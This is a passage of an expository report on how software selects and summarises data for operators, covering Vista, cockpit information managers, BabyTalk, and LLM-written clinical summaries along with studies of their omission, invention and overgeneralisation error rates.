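An item that doesn't change the decision has no value. For example, once the engineer has seen the trend plot, a voltage reading that lowers the chance of a leak from 6% to 5% has zero value because the engineer continues the burn either way. This can undervalue evidence that confirms a decision, since a real engineer might hesitate at 6% and a confirming reading could end the hesitation. Horvitz and Barry suggest a refinement that could give such readings some value by making the expected delay depend on how unsure the operator is likely to be.

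This version of the calculation assumes that the operator reasons like an expert. To drop the assumption, the software needs a model of what a particular operator would do with each set of data. The result is the expected value of displayed information:

EVDI = Σᵢ *p*(*Aᵢ* | *E*, *e*) *Uᵢ*(*t*′) − Σᵢ *p*(*Aᵢ* | *E*) *Uᵢ*(*t*)

where

*Uᵢ*(*t*) = Σⱼ *p*(*Hⱼ* | all data) *u*(*Aᵢ*, *Hⱼ*, *t*)

Here *E* is the data on the screen, *e* is the extra item, and *p*(*Aᵢ* | *E*) is the probability that the operator takes action *Aᵢ* after seeing *E*. The engine's possible states are *Hⱼ*, and *u* is the value of taking an action in a given state after a delay. Reading the screen takes time *t* without the item and *t*′ with it. The formula averages over the actions the operator might take, but calculates each action's value from the software's own estimate of the engine's state.

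If only one action is right, the formula simplifies to the increase in the chance of the right action, times the loss from a wrong action, minus the loss from delay. Suppose a wrong action reduces the value of the outcome by 100 and the delay from reading an item reduces it by 2. The software shows an item that raises the chance of the right action from 0.80 to 0.95, because the item is worth 0.15 × 100 − 2, or 13. It hides an item that raises the chance from 0.95 to 0.96, because that item is worth 0.01 × 100 − 2, or −1.

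The value lost to reading time depends on how urgent the situation is. If the item takes 4 seconds to read and each second of delay reduces its value by half a unit, reading it loses 2 units. In an emergency where each second loses 5 units, reading it loses 20, and the item's net value falls from 13 to −5. The screen should therefore show less as time gets shorter, even though the operator may want more. The calculation requires a good estimate of how much extra data slows or confuses people, which Horvitz and Barry hoped psychologists would supply. They note that designers can also leave out the loss from reading time and show any item that could change the best action.

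The number of possible screens is another difficulty, since thirty items, each shown or hidden, can make about a billion combinations. Valuing one item at a time is much quicker but can miss items that matter only together. For example, if one of two linked tanks loses pressure, the most likely cause may be a faulty sensor, while a drop in both suggests a leak. Neither reading alone would change the decision, so valuing them one at a time would leave both hidden. Horvitz and Barry propose grouping related data in advance and valuing each group.

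The version of Vista that went into service in 1993 used simpler rules. Designers had set a preferred level of detail for each engine system in each phase, such as a critical burn or a coast in orbit. A system's panel could expand from a short summary to a fuller one, depending on the faults the network inferred. The panels kept their relative positions, so engineers did not have to search for them. A prototype of the next version used the newer calculation of value to highlight important readings in colour. Horvitz and Barry thought the version of the calculation that assumes an expert operator suited live missions, because only experts made decisions during them. They thought the version with a model of the operator was more useful for training.

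To model trainees, experienced instructors took the expert network and deleted the distinctions and causes that a beginner would not know. They were comfortable doing this, but it took effort. A trainee's beliefs about a fault do not determine what the trainee will do, so Horvitz and Barry tried assuming that trainees pick the action they think best and, more cautiously, that trainees are just more likely to pick actions that seem better to them. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, which is weak evidence that anyone made better decisions with it.

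The method also makes it harder to separate analysis from recommendation. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished the two by whether the software makes assumptions about costs and values, and this software needs those assumptions to choose even one reading. Vista made this visible by also listing possible actions in order of expected value, but a display that only filtered data would contain a recommendation the engineer could not see. One option Horvitz and Barry describe is to look for the smallest set of readings that leads to the action the expert model rates best. If the model were wrong, the display might omit the readings that could reveal the error. Horvitz and Barry suggest combining this option with an easy way to call up other data, and Vista gave engineers manual access to all its data.

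### Inferring the task in a cockpit

A cockpit information manager uses what the crew is doing as context. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force began the Pilot's Associate programme in 1986 to build an assistant for fighter pilots, and the Army's later helicopter version included the Cockpit Information Manager.

Most of the choices about what the software shows come before take-off. A designer records the information each task requires, in order of priority, and the symbols, pages or sounds that can convey it. The designer also records the pilots' preferences, such as where a pop-up window should appear. For each mission, the software then loads the plan as a network of tasks.

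In flight, the software's two main inputs are a model of the state of the aircraft and the battlefield, and the task network, which shows which tasks are active, finished or still to come. A sensor reading or a pilot's action can activate a task. Sensors miss some dangers, such as small-arms fire, which the technology of the time could not detect, so a separate module compares the crew's behaviour with stored patterns. If a pilot suddenly takes evasive action, swings the weapons round and starts talking on the radio, the module can infer that the crew has met an enemy that no sensor has registered.

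When the set of active tasks changes, the software works out a new layout. It divides the tasks between the two pilots and the automation, then tries to meet each task's information needs with the available screens and sounds. It counts the compromises, such as a missing item, a window in an unexpected place or a screen that changes too much, and combines this count with an estimate of the workload to score the layout. If there is time, it tries other layouts, and when time runs out it sends the best one to the screens.

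A layout that fits the new task slightly better can score lower than the existing one because switching to it would disrupt the screen, so the pilots did not see constant changes. Miller writes that the software recalculated at every change of task but only occasionally altered what the crew saw.

Eight pilots flew simulated missions with the system in early 1998. They rated the usefulness of four display functions on a five-point scale: choosing pages, choosing symbols, placing windows, and panning and zooming the map. Three of the four reached the team's preset standard of 3.5. The pilots reported that the software frequently recognised when they meant to react to an enemy, but it sometimes reacted when they intended to fly on. They could switch off any function, but all eight left everything on during the full missions.

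Workload on a standard questionnaire averaged 46 points with the complete assistant and 57 without it. The complete assistant included planning and assessment modules, so the difference cannot be attributed to the display manager alone. The team had implemented intent inference for only one task, reacting to an enemy, and the published results are the pilots' opinions. Those opinions show that the pilots accepted a display that rearranged itself, which had been in doubt, but not that they flew better because of it.

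Mosier and colleagues point out that pilots may find it hard to follow how these systems assess a situation. One module rates properties such as the importance and scope of information from 0 to 10, which is not how a pilot thinks about a threat. The systems don't give reasons for their assessments, and pilots cannot ask for them. The Air Force's version also lacked the Army's buttons for correcting an inferred task, so pilots who disagreed with it could only ignore its suggestions. Mosier and colleagues cite Air Force results from 1995 in which workload rose when priorities changed quickly and pilots shifted tasks to the assistant, although the system was meant to help most at such times.

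Later designs apply the approach to more ordinary flying. MITRE's Digital Copilot, for people who fly small aircraft alone, uses 10 algorithms to infer what the pilot intends and offers 25 kinds of help. For example, it can read out airport information when the aircraft comes within a certain distance of its destination. It also answers some spoken questions, such as whether the control tower will be open on arrival, so the pilot supplies some of the context directly. Early simulator tests were promising, although some pilots worried that unrequested announcements might be badly timed or based on a wrong guess about their intentions.

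### Writing a summary by rule

A cockpit manager chooses among screens and symbols that designers drew in advance, but a text generator must also express the data in sentences. In the BabyTalk project, researchers at the universities of Aberdeen and Edinburgh built several generators for neonatal intensive care. The prototype BT-45 summarised about 45 minutes of data. In that time, a monitor that stores one value a second produces 2,700 values for heart rate alone.

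BT-45 had two inputs: the continuous readings from the monitors and the notes that staff had entered about treatments and observations. It also relied on an ontology, a structured list of the things that can happen in such a unit and how they are related. The software worked in four stages, illustrated here with an invented baby:

1. Signal analysis finds features in the readings. The heart rate drops from 150 to 70 at 10:38 and recovers after half a minute. The oxygen reading falls to zero for three seconds, which suggests a loose sensor, so the software discards it.
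2. Data interpretation turns these features into medical events and connects them with the notes. A nurse recorded suction of the baby's airway at 10:37. Suction can slow the heart, so a rule links the two events.
3. Document planning selects the most important events and arranges them as a tree, with related events on neighbouring branches.
4. The last stage chooses the words, combines short statements into sentences and applies the rules of grammar.

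The output might read, "After suction at 10:37, the heart rate fell to 70 for half a minute." Staff perform suction routinely, so the summary would probably not include it on its own, but here it explains the slow heart rate. A filter that judged each event separately could report the drop without its likely cause.

Grouping can also bring small events into the summary. Suppose the baby's oxygen level dips briefly 12 times in 45 minutes. Each dip may be too small to mention, but a run of 12 could be the most important thing that happened. The planner can select the run only if an earlier stage has grouped the dips into one event. The software therefore starts selecting facts in the first two stages, before it has a list of events to choose from.

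A related program, BT-Nurse, wrote a summary of a whole shift for the nurse taking over. Its source records were incomplete and often in abbreviated language. It first matched entries to the ontology, so that a note about sodium chloride infusing became a drug given by infusion. It then tried to fill gaps. If nobody had entered when staff put in a breathing tube, the program estimated the time from the hourly records of the baby's ventilation. Such an estimate may be reasonable, but a reader can't tell it from a recorded time unless the text says so.

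The context in these programs came largely from the reader's role. A doctor making an immediate treatment decision needs the last few minutes in detail, while a nurse starting a shift needs an overview of the past 12 hours. The project also worked on summaries for parents. The slow heart rate after suction might be described in the doctor's text, included only in a count in the nurse's, and left out of the parents'. The designers have to decide in advance what each audience wants to know.

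Because the selection follows rules, an engineer can trace why the summary left out an event by finding the stage that dropped it and the rule or score responsible. The same data also produce the same text every time, unless the designers add some variation. However, the program can mention only events for which somebody has written a concept and a rule, and adding a new ward or a new type of reader means writing more of both.

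### Summaries from a language model

A large language model, trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, removes most of that work. It can read an abbreviated nursing note without a dictionary of abbreviations, and it can write for a different audience when its instructions change. In 2025, Stanford Medicine began testing one such system with its clinicians, ChatEHR, which answers questions about a patient's record and can summarise it.

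The process usually starts with a request, either typed by a clinician or stored by the hospital for a routine job such as a shift handover. The software then gathers material from the record. It may follow a fixed rule, for example by taking all notes and laboratory results from the past 48 hours. It may also search by meaning. A separate model converts the request and each passage of the record into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software ranks the passages by a measure such as

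similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

where *q* is the list for the request and *d* is the list for a passage. The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The software passes only the highest-ranked passages to the language model, because a long record can exceed what the model can take in at once, and longer inputs are slower and more expensive.

A careful design handles monitor readings separately. It runs a step like BT-45's signal analysis first and gives the model the results as text. Ordinary code can find the exact value and time of the lowest blood pressure, and one line reporting them takes up far less space than thousands of raw values.

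Next, the software combines the selected material with an instruction, such as to summarise the past 12 hours for the incoming nurse in under 200 words, list changes in treatment first, and give a time for every reading. The model then generates the summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the instruction, the passages and the text so far. A language model selects events and words them together, whereas BT-45 did this in two separate stages. The language model doesn't produce an importance score that an engineer could inspect, and it may include different events if it runs twice on the same record.

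Some systems also check the text they generate. The software can link each sentence to the passage that supports it, so that the reader can compare them. A second model, or the same model with a different instruction, can look for statements that the passages don't support. In many hospital uses, a clinician also reads and edits the text before it enters the record.

These checks are better at finding additions than omissions. If the summary mentions a drug that the patient never received, the checker will find no passage to support it. But every sentence in a summary can be correct even if it leaves out an allergy. A checker that compares the summary with the retrieved passages may notice the omission if one of them mentions the allergy, but not if the search never found that passage. If a complete summary depends on five passages and the search has an independent 95% chance of finding each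 one, it will find all five only about 77% of the time. The software can recover a missing passage only by searching again.

Designers can reduce the problem by always retrieving certain items, such as allergies, current drugs and abnormal test results. They can also give the checker a list of what a good summary must contain. Both methods require someone to decide in advance what will matter, as the designers of BT-45 did.

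A control room could use the same process on its shift logs. If an engineer asked why a pump ran at half speed overnight, the software would search the log for entries about that pump. But the cause could be in an entry that describes a cooling-water valve and doesn't mention the pump. A search by similarity may rank that entry low, whereas a model of how the plant's parts are connected would help the software find it.

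### Context that nobody listed

Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, argue that designers have often misunderstood why people struggle with large amounts of data. They wrote the report for the US Air Force and drew on studies of shuttle mission control, flight decks, nuclear plants and operating rooms. If the trouble is clutter, the remedy is to show fewer items. If there is too much work for the time available, automation can do some of it. But if nobody knows beforehand which data will be informative, a program has no reliable basis for choosing what to remove or condense.

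This happens because the significance of a reading depends on other readings and on what the operator expects and is trying to do. A pressure of zero is alarming in a running pump and normal in one shut down for repair. It becomes alarming again if the crew is about to need that pump as a backup. A designer can write rules for these three cases, but 20 circumstances that may each be present or absent have about a million combinations. The situations in which operators most need help are also often ones no one foresaw. A controller recalled that when lightning struck Apollo 12, every alarm light came on, and the lights were no help in finding out what had gone wrong.

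Woods and colleagues illustrate the human side with a printout from a radio telescope that Ohio astronomers used to search for signals from other civilisations. Its 50 columns of characters, one for each radio channel, showed how far the signal stood above the background. In August 1977, one column contained the sequence 6, E, Q, U, J, 5, where letters stood for values above 9. Jerry Ehman, one of the astronomers, wrote "Wow!" beside it. He recognised its importance because he knew what the characters meant, what years of ordinary background looked like and what he was searching for.

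The telescope had two beams, so a steady source in the sky should have appeared twice, a few minutes apart, but this signal appeared only once. To keep interference off the printout, an engineer could sensibly have written a filter that removed any signal seen in only one beam. That filter would have deleted the most interesting line in the record. Nobody has established what the signal was, and it never returned, so we can't say whether the filter would have hidden a discovery. But the example shows that a reasonable rule can remove data an expert would stop to look at.

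The argument has limits. Miller's team organised their display around tasks because military crews train extensively in set procedures and most situations have an established response. In that setting, a list made in advance can cover a large share of what happens, and the pilots' ratings suggest that the team's list did. Unfiltered data also have drawbacks. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that the printout demanded great expertise and that people working with such displays often miss important information.

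Horvitz and Barry's method partly solves the problem of combinations. A Bayesian network calculates the meaning of a reading from the other readings, so it doesn't need a rule for each of a million situations. But it needs a variable for every cause that could matter. Without a variable for a crack in a particular pipe, the network will attribute the crack's effects to something else, perhaps a failed sensor, and may hide the readings that don't fit. Horvitz and Barry recognised this weakness and wanted future versions to estimate how reliable the network's conclusions were.

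When operators can type questions, they supply the context at the moment it is needed, so the designer no longer has to foresee what will be significant. The operator has to guess it instead, and this works well when the operator knows what to ask. Suppose a patient develops a rash, and a letter from 2019 records that amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, once made her face swell. A nurse who suspects the antibiotic can ask about past reactions to it, and the search will probably find the letter. But a nurse who suspects the new bed linen will ask about that, and may miss the letter.

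Woods and colleagues recommend displays that show data in the context of the relationships, events and contrasts that matter in the operator's work, so that unusual readings stand out. The A380 crew did something similar in their heads when they stopped going through failures and began to list what they could still use. A display could have grouped the remaining brakes, flight controls and usable fuel on one page. Designers would still have to choose the groups, but if they chose poorly, the crew could still see the readings and regroup them.

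## How summaries fail

Software can retrieve the right part of a record and still write a misleading summary of it. Suppose a ward's record for one patient contains these three entries.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | Potassium 6.1 mmol/L. Laboratory comment: damaged sample, result may be falsely high |
| 08:20 | Doctor's note: possible high potassium, heart tracing normal, repeat the test before treating |
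| 09:00 | Repeat potassium 4.3 mmol/L |

A normal potassium level is roughly 3.5 to 5 mmol/L, and a level above 6 can disturb the heartbeat. Red blood cells contain far more potassium than the fluid around them, so if cells burst in the sample, the laboratory measures a high level that the patient never had. A good summary for the next shift would be, "Potassium was normal at 4.3 at 09:00. An earlier reading of 6.1 probably came from a damaged sample."

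### Seven kinds of error

The same record can produce at least seven kinds of bad summary.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Potassium was 6.1 at 08:00." | The repeat test is missing |
| Invention | "Potassium was 6.1 and fell to 4.3 after insulin." | Nobody gave insulin |
| Overgeneralisation | "The patient tends to have high potassium." | One reading has become a lasting trait |
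| Misplaced emphasis | "Potassium was 6.1 at 08:00, and a doctor reviewed the patient and the heart tracing. The sample was damaged, and a repeat was 4.3." | Every statement is true, but the false alarm comes first and takes up most of the text |
| Lost time order | "Potassium readings this morning were 4.3 and 6.1." | The level seems to be rising |
| Lost uncertainty | "At 08:20 the doctor diagnosed high potassium." | The doctor wrote "possible" |
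| Repetition of an error in the source | "Potassium fell from 6.1 to 4.3 in an hour." | If the laboratory had missed the damage, this would match the record, but the level was never 6.1 |

The omission could lead a doctor who reads only the 08:00 result to give insulin, which moves potassium out of the blood and into the cells. This patient's potassium is already normal, and insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously. The invented insulin makes the fall from 6.1 to 4.3 look like the result of treatment, so the next doctor may look for the cause of a high potassium level that never existed.

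Clinicians also leave out uncertainty when they write notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. One note recorded "I think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) as a definite diagnosis.

Most accuracy tests compare a summary with its source, so they count an error copied from the source as correct. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) changed terms in real radiology reports, such as "mild" to "severe", and gave a summary credit if it repeated the change. This is a reasonable standard for software that shouldn't second-guess a radiologist, but a system that does well on it will also repeat a radiologist's dictation errors.

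### Why omissions are hard to see

Omissions are harder to catch than invented statements because they give the reader no specific claim to check against the record. For example, a summary may correctly report "Potassium was 6.1 at 08:00" but leave out a later test. A nurse may suspect that someone repeated the test, because staff usually repeat an alarming result, but she can't tell from the summary whether they did or what they found.

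Even with the full record at hand, finding omissions takes more work than finding invented facts, because the reviewer has to read all of it, decide which facts matter, and check whether the summary includes each one. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,000 hospital admissions whose notes contain 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per admission, whereas a summary might have 20.

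People also disagree about which facts matter. Any summary leaves out most of the record, so a missing fact counts as an error only if it was important. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same details, the models agreed barely more often than chance. They reached substantial agreement in a later comparison, in which both used a written set of rules.

Fox and colleagues also tested language models that check a note against the transcript of a consultation. They used 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy with one fault, and measured how well a checker told the two apart. A score of 0.5 is chance. Eight checker designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the fault was an added or altered statement, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. The checkers had access to the transcript, but a nurse with only a summary would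 not.

Physicians may be less prone to this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as other errors.

### Counting errors in clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported what was then the largest manual count of errors in model-written clinical notes. They tested 18 set-ups, most of which used GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of 25 mock consultations with a family doctor. The set-ups differed mainly in their instructions and number of steps.

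Two doctors reviewed every note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers counted a sentence in the note as an invention (a "hallucination" in much of the literature) if nothing in the transcript supported it. They counted a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

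| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of inventions) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Average errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |

The notes had nine times as many omissions as inventions. The percentage for omissions is only a little more than twice the percentage for inventions because omissions are measured as a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which were almost four times as long as the notes, while inventions are measured as a share of the sentences in the notes. An invention was more likely to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one.

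Of the inventions, 43% were fabricated information and 30% were negations of clinically relevant information. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had mentioned. The scheme had no separate category for misplaced emphasis or lost time order, so the 1.47% does not show how common these errors were.

An error rate per sentence looks smaller than the risk for a whole note. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being an invention and the errors are independent, the chance that a 20-sentence note contains at least one is

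1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 26%.

The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, which gives 35%.

The errors were probably not independent. In one set-up, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This set-up produced 54 of the 191 inventions but only 25 of the 450 notes. If its notes were of average length, about 7.5% of its sentences were inventions, compared with 1.1% in the other set-ups. The chance of at least one invention in a 20-sentence note would then be about 79% there and 20% in the others.

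Errors can also cluster within a note. If the model confuses two drugs, the mistake may appear in the history, the assessment and the plan. At the study's overall rate, a 20-sentence note contains 0.29 inventions on average. If they always came in groups of three, only about one note in ten would contain any.

The overall rate doesn't describe any single product, because it averages good and bad set-ups. Clinicians wrote the notes in one set, and another test started from a deliberately faulty note. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline instructions.

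### Summaries by models and by physicians

A model's error rate is more informative when compared with that of the people who would otherwise write the summaries. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, studied model-written summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. According to Lin and colleagues, 47% of the GPT-4 summaries left out information and 42% included invented information, but there are no human figures to compare these with.

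*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), from the same university, compared two versions of the narrative part of the discharge summary for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. The patient's own physician wrote one, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the other from the patient's notes. Physicians then reviewed both versions without knowing which was which. Two reviewers checked each narrative for errors against the full set of notes.

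| Average errors per narrative | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Inventions | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The model left out twice as much, but the difference in how much the two versions invented was small enough to be due to chance. Reviewers rated the versions about equally for overall quality, and found the model's text more concise but less comprehensive. The average error was potentially as harmful in one version as in the other, but the model made more errors, so reviewers gave its narratives a higher overall harm score. Both scores were low, at 0.84 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7. Six of the model's errors could have caused permanent harm or worse, and five of those were omissions.

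Some of the physicians' "inventions" may have been true. A physician who has treated a patient for days knows things that aren't in the notes, and a reviewer who has only the notes can't confirm them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) makes the same point about summaries in general. People more often add outside information deliberately, to give context, while models more often make it up, so counting all of it as invention is unfair to human writers.

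Other comparisons mostly show the same difference in completeness. Asgari and colleagues found that the clinicians' notes contained slightly more inventions than the model's, but fewer omissions. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians reviewed 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital in April 2025 without knowing the source of each summary. They rated the model's summaries less complete than the physicians', about equally correct and more concise.

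The Dutch result for correctness is better than an earlier one from emergency medicine. In the 2024 paper *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the model's notes scored 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and the physicians' scored 4.90. The two studies used different records and reviewers, so the difference between their results is weak evidence that models had improved.

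### Whether error rates have fallen

Studies from 2026 suggest that newer models invent very little in some tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered questions about research papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers and invented or distorted nothing. Two smaller models made such errors in 2 and 7 answers. But 67 of GPT-5's answers and 68 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's left out something that the experts' answers included. The smaller models omitted slightly less.

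Studies of patient records also continue to find omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on summaries built into their hospital's record system. Most comments were positive, but Lin and colleagues count 46 omissions and 5 inventions reported in them. In one of the inventions, the summary called a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, "severe". Physicians can comment only on errors they notice, so the true numbers may be higher.

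Lin and colleagues looked for omissions more systematically in 25 summaries of hospital stays that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. Their software listed up to ten possible omissions per summary for two clinicians to review. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary. This figure can't be compared with the 1.75 for GPT-4 Turbo, because the San Francisco reviewers had to find the omissions themselves. When Lin and colleagues used another program to list possible omissions in the same summaries, clinicians confirmed only 3.3 per summary, so the count depends heavily on how thorough the search is.

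Products in daily use still invent things too. For *One note in three* (2026), Fox's group tested three commercial scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. They ran the same 142 consultations through all three and verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The most common failures were missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. Two of the scribes also described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

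Some of these failures may come from the test conditions. The share falls to 24.8% if invented identity details and dates are excluded, since a real patient record would have supplied them. The lead author works for a company that evaluates such software. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that relies on what doctors remember, gives a similar impression. Of the British family doctors who used scribes, 44% reported errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation.

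Inventions can outnumber omissions. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* used Asgari's categories at a Japanese hospital and found 19 inventions, 10 of them major, and one omission. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* found an average of 2.8 mistakes per summary in 25 German summaries. A third of them gave the wrong age for the patient, because the model had to calculate it from the date of birth. Ordinary code can do this calculation before the model starts writing, so the error is more a flaw in the system's design than in the model.

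*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, notes that published invention rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The range is partly due to different units, since inventions in 1.47% of sentences can affect a third of notes. To show whether rates have fallen, a study would have to run older and newer models on the same records and count errors the same way. The evidence above suggests that strong models now rarely invent information when answering questions about a single document, but it does not show that omissions have declined. Most of the models in the 2026 studies date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones.

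### Conclusions that become too broad or too certain

A sentence can have support in the source and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested this with 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- a result for a limited group becomes a statement about a whole category, so that a drug that helped some participants "helps patients";
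- a past result becomes a present fact, so that "was associated" becomes "is associated";
- a finding becomes advice, so that support for a diet becomes a recommendation that patients should follow it.

One abstract concluded that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the comparison with a placebo, the dose and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety.

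Models varied widely in how often their summaries contained broad conclusions. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one. When given a simple request for a summary, Llama 3.3 included one in 89 of its summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65, DeepSeek in 46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31. Claude's result was not significantly different from that of the original abstracts. As of March 2025, most of the newer models did worse than the older ones.

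Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for physicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The difference in how often broad conclusions appeared is smaller than the difference in odds. For example, if 20 of every 100 expert summaries had one, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, or about 55 of every 100 model summaries, which is less than three times as many.

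The test measured wording, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim. A change from "was" to "is", which many readers would consider harmless, counted as much as new advice to patients. The experts were also unusually careful writers, so a comparison with university press releases might have favoured the models.

The radiology test by Paschali and colleagues measured how often models lose finer distinctions. Six models summarized 300 original reports, and versions of them with altered terms, for patients. Summaries by GPT-5-mini, which scored best, still failed to reflect 22.3% of the changes in diagnostic certainty and 21.2% of the changes in descriptive terms such as "substantial". A model could also fail by leaving the detail out of both summaries, which is sometimes a sensible choice in a text for patients.

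These rates don't estimate how often ordinary summaries are wrong, because some altered reports contained up to 16 changes and combinations that no radiologist would write. Another language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of two radiologists. The radiologists agreed with each other no better, which suggests that even experts find the task hard to judge.

### How the request changes the summary

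The wording of a request can change the impression a summary gives, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the patient with the damaged potassium sample also fell on the way to the bathroom at 03:00, without injury, and walked well with a physiotherapist at 10:00. A nurse asks for "safety concerns since midnight", and the summary starts with the fall, then mentions the reading of 6.1 and the normal repeat. A doctor arranging the patient's discharge asks for "evidence that the patient is ready to go home". This summary reports the normal potassium, the normal heart tracing and the good walk, but leaves out the fall because it is not evidence of readiness.

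Both answers follow their instructions, and a checker would find support for every sentence. They differ because the request affects which passages the software retrieves, which facts the model treats as relevant, and which it puts first. A length limit strengthens the effect, because a fact that is slightly less relevant to the request may be left out. If the doctor's summary goes into the record without the question, a later reader may mistake it for a balanced account of the night.

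A request can also lead a model to go beyond the evidence. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini summarise the top five search results for each of ten queries. Five of the ten summaries were fully correct. Three contained speculation about how a result might relate to the query. One rater attributed an example of this speculation to the instruction to relate results to the query, although the instructions also told the model to avoid interpretation. Given the same instructions, Llama 4 Scout did not speculate in this way, but it gave wrong study numbers more often.

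Asking a model to be accurate may not help. Peters and Chin-Yee tested two prompts, one that simply requested a summary and one that also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of each model's summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
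| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, though it lowered them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this explanation. They tried only one wording of the request, so another might have worked better.

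More specific instructions have had better results. In one set-up, Asgari's team told GPT-4 that every decision was a matter of life and death and had to be 100% accurate. A later version replaced this sentence with detailed rules, such as always recording whether the patient has drug allergies, including important negative findings and keeping any quantities. Major omissions across the 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, and major inventions from 4 to 1. The team changed several parts of the instructions at once, so the improvement can't be credited to any single rule. They also refined the instructions on the same consultations they used to measure the errors, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

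Detailed instructions can still leave dangerous gaps in a summary. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a patient whose physician had changed several medicines, including a switch from atenolol to metoprolol, a similar heart drug. The paper reports that the model with generic instructions left out all the medicines. The model with detailed instructions told the patient about the new metoprolol and the blood thinners, but not to stop taking atenolol. A patient who followed that text exactly might take both heart drugs, which could slow the heart too much.

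## What operators understand from predictions, graphs and summaries

A forecast or summary can be correct and still fail to help the person who reads it. Researchers have tested whether it helps by asking operators which display they prefer, looking for signs of how well they understand the situation, and scoring the actions they choose. These measures can give different results. For example, a nurse may prefer graphs because she has used them for years, and correctly read from one that a baby's oxygen is falling, but still choose the wrong treatment.

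Understanding is the hardest outcome to measure and opinion the easiest. Researchers could test understanding directly by stopping a simulation without warning, hiding the screen, and asking the pilot where the other aircraft is and where it is heading. Inferring understanding from workload ratings or the pilot's next action is simpler, but a pilot can also turn the right way by luck or by obeying a symbol.

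### Showing where another aircraft will be

In the 1990s, the FAA and NASA were studying free flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and take over from controllers the job of staying clear of other aircraft. Pilots would need a traffic display for this, and designers had to decide how much predicting it should do. Wickens and Morphew (1997), in *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, compared three versions:

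- The baseline display showed the current positions of the pilot's aircraft and one other, the intruder. A line from the nose of the pilot's aircraft showed its path over the next 45 seconds.
- The intruder predictor display added a similar line for the intruder.
- The threat vector display also showed where and when the two aircraft would be closest.

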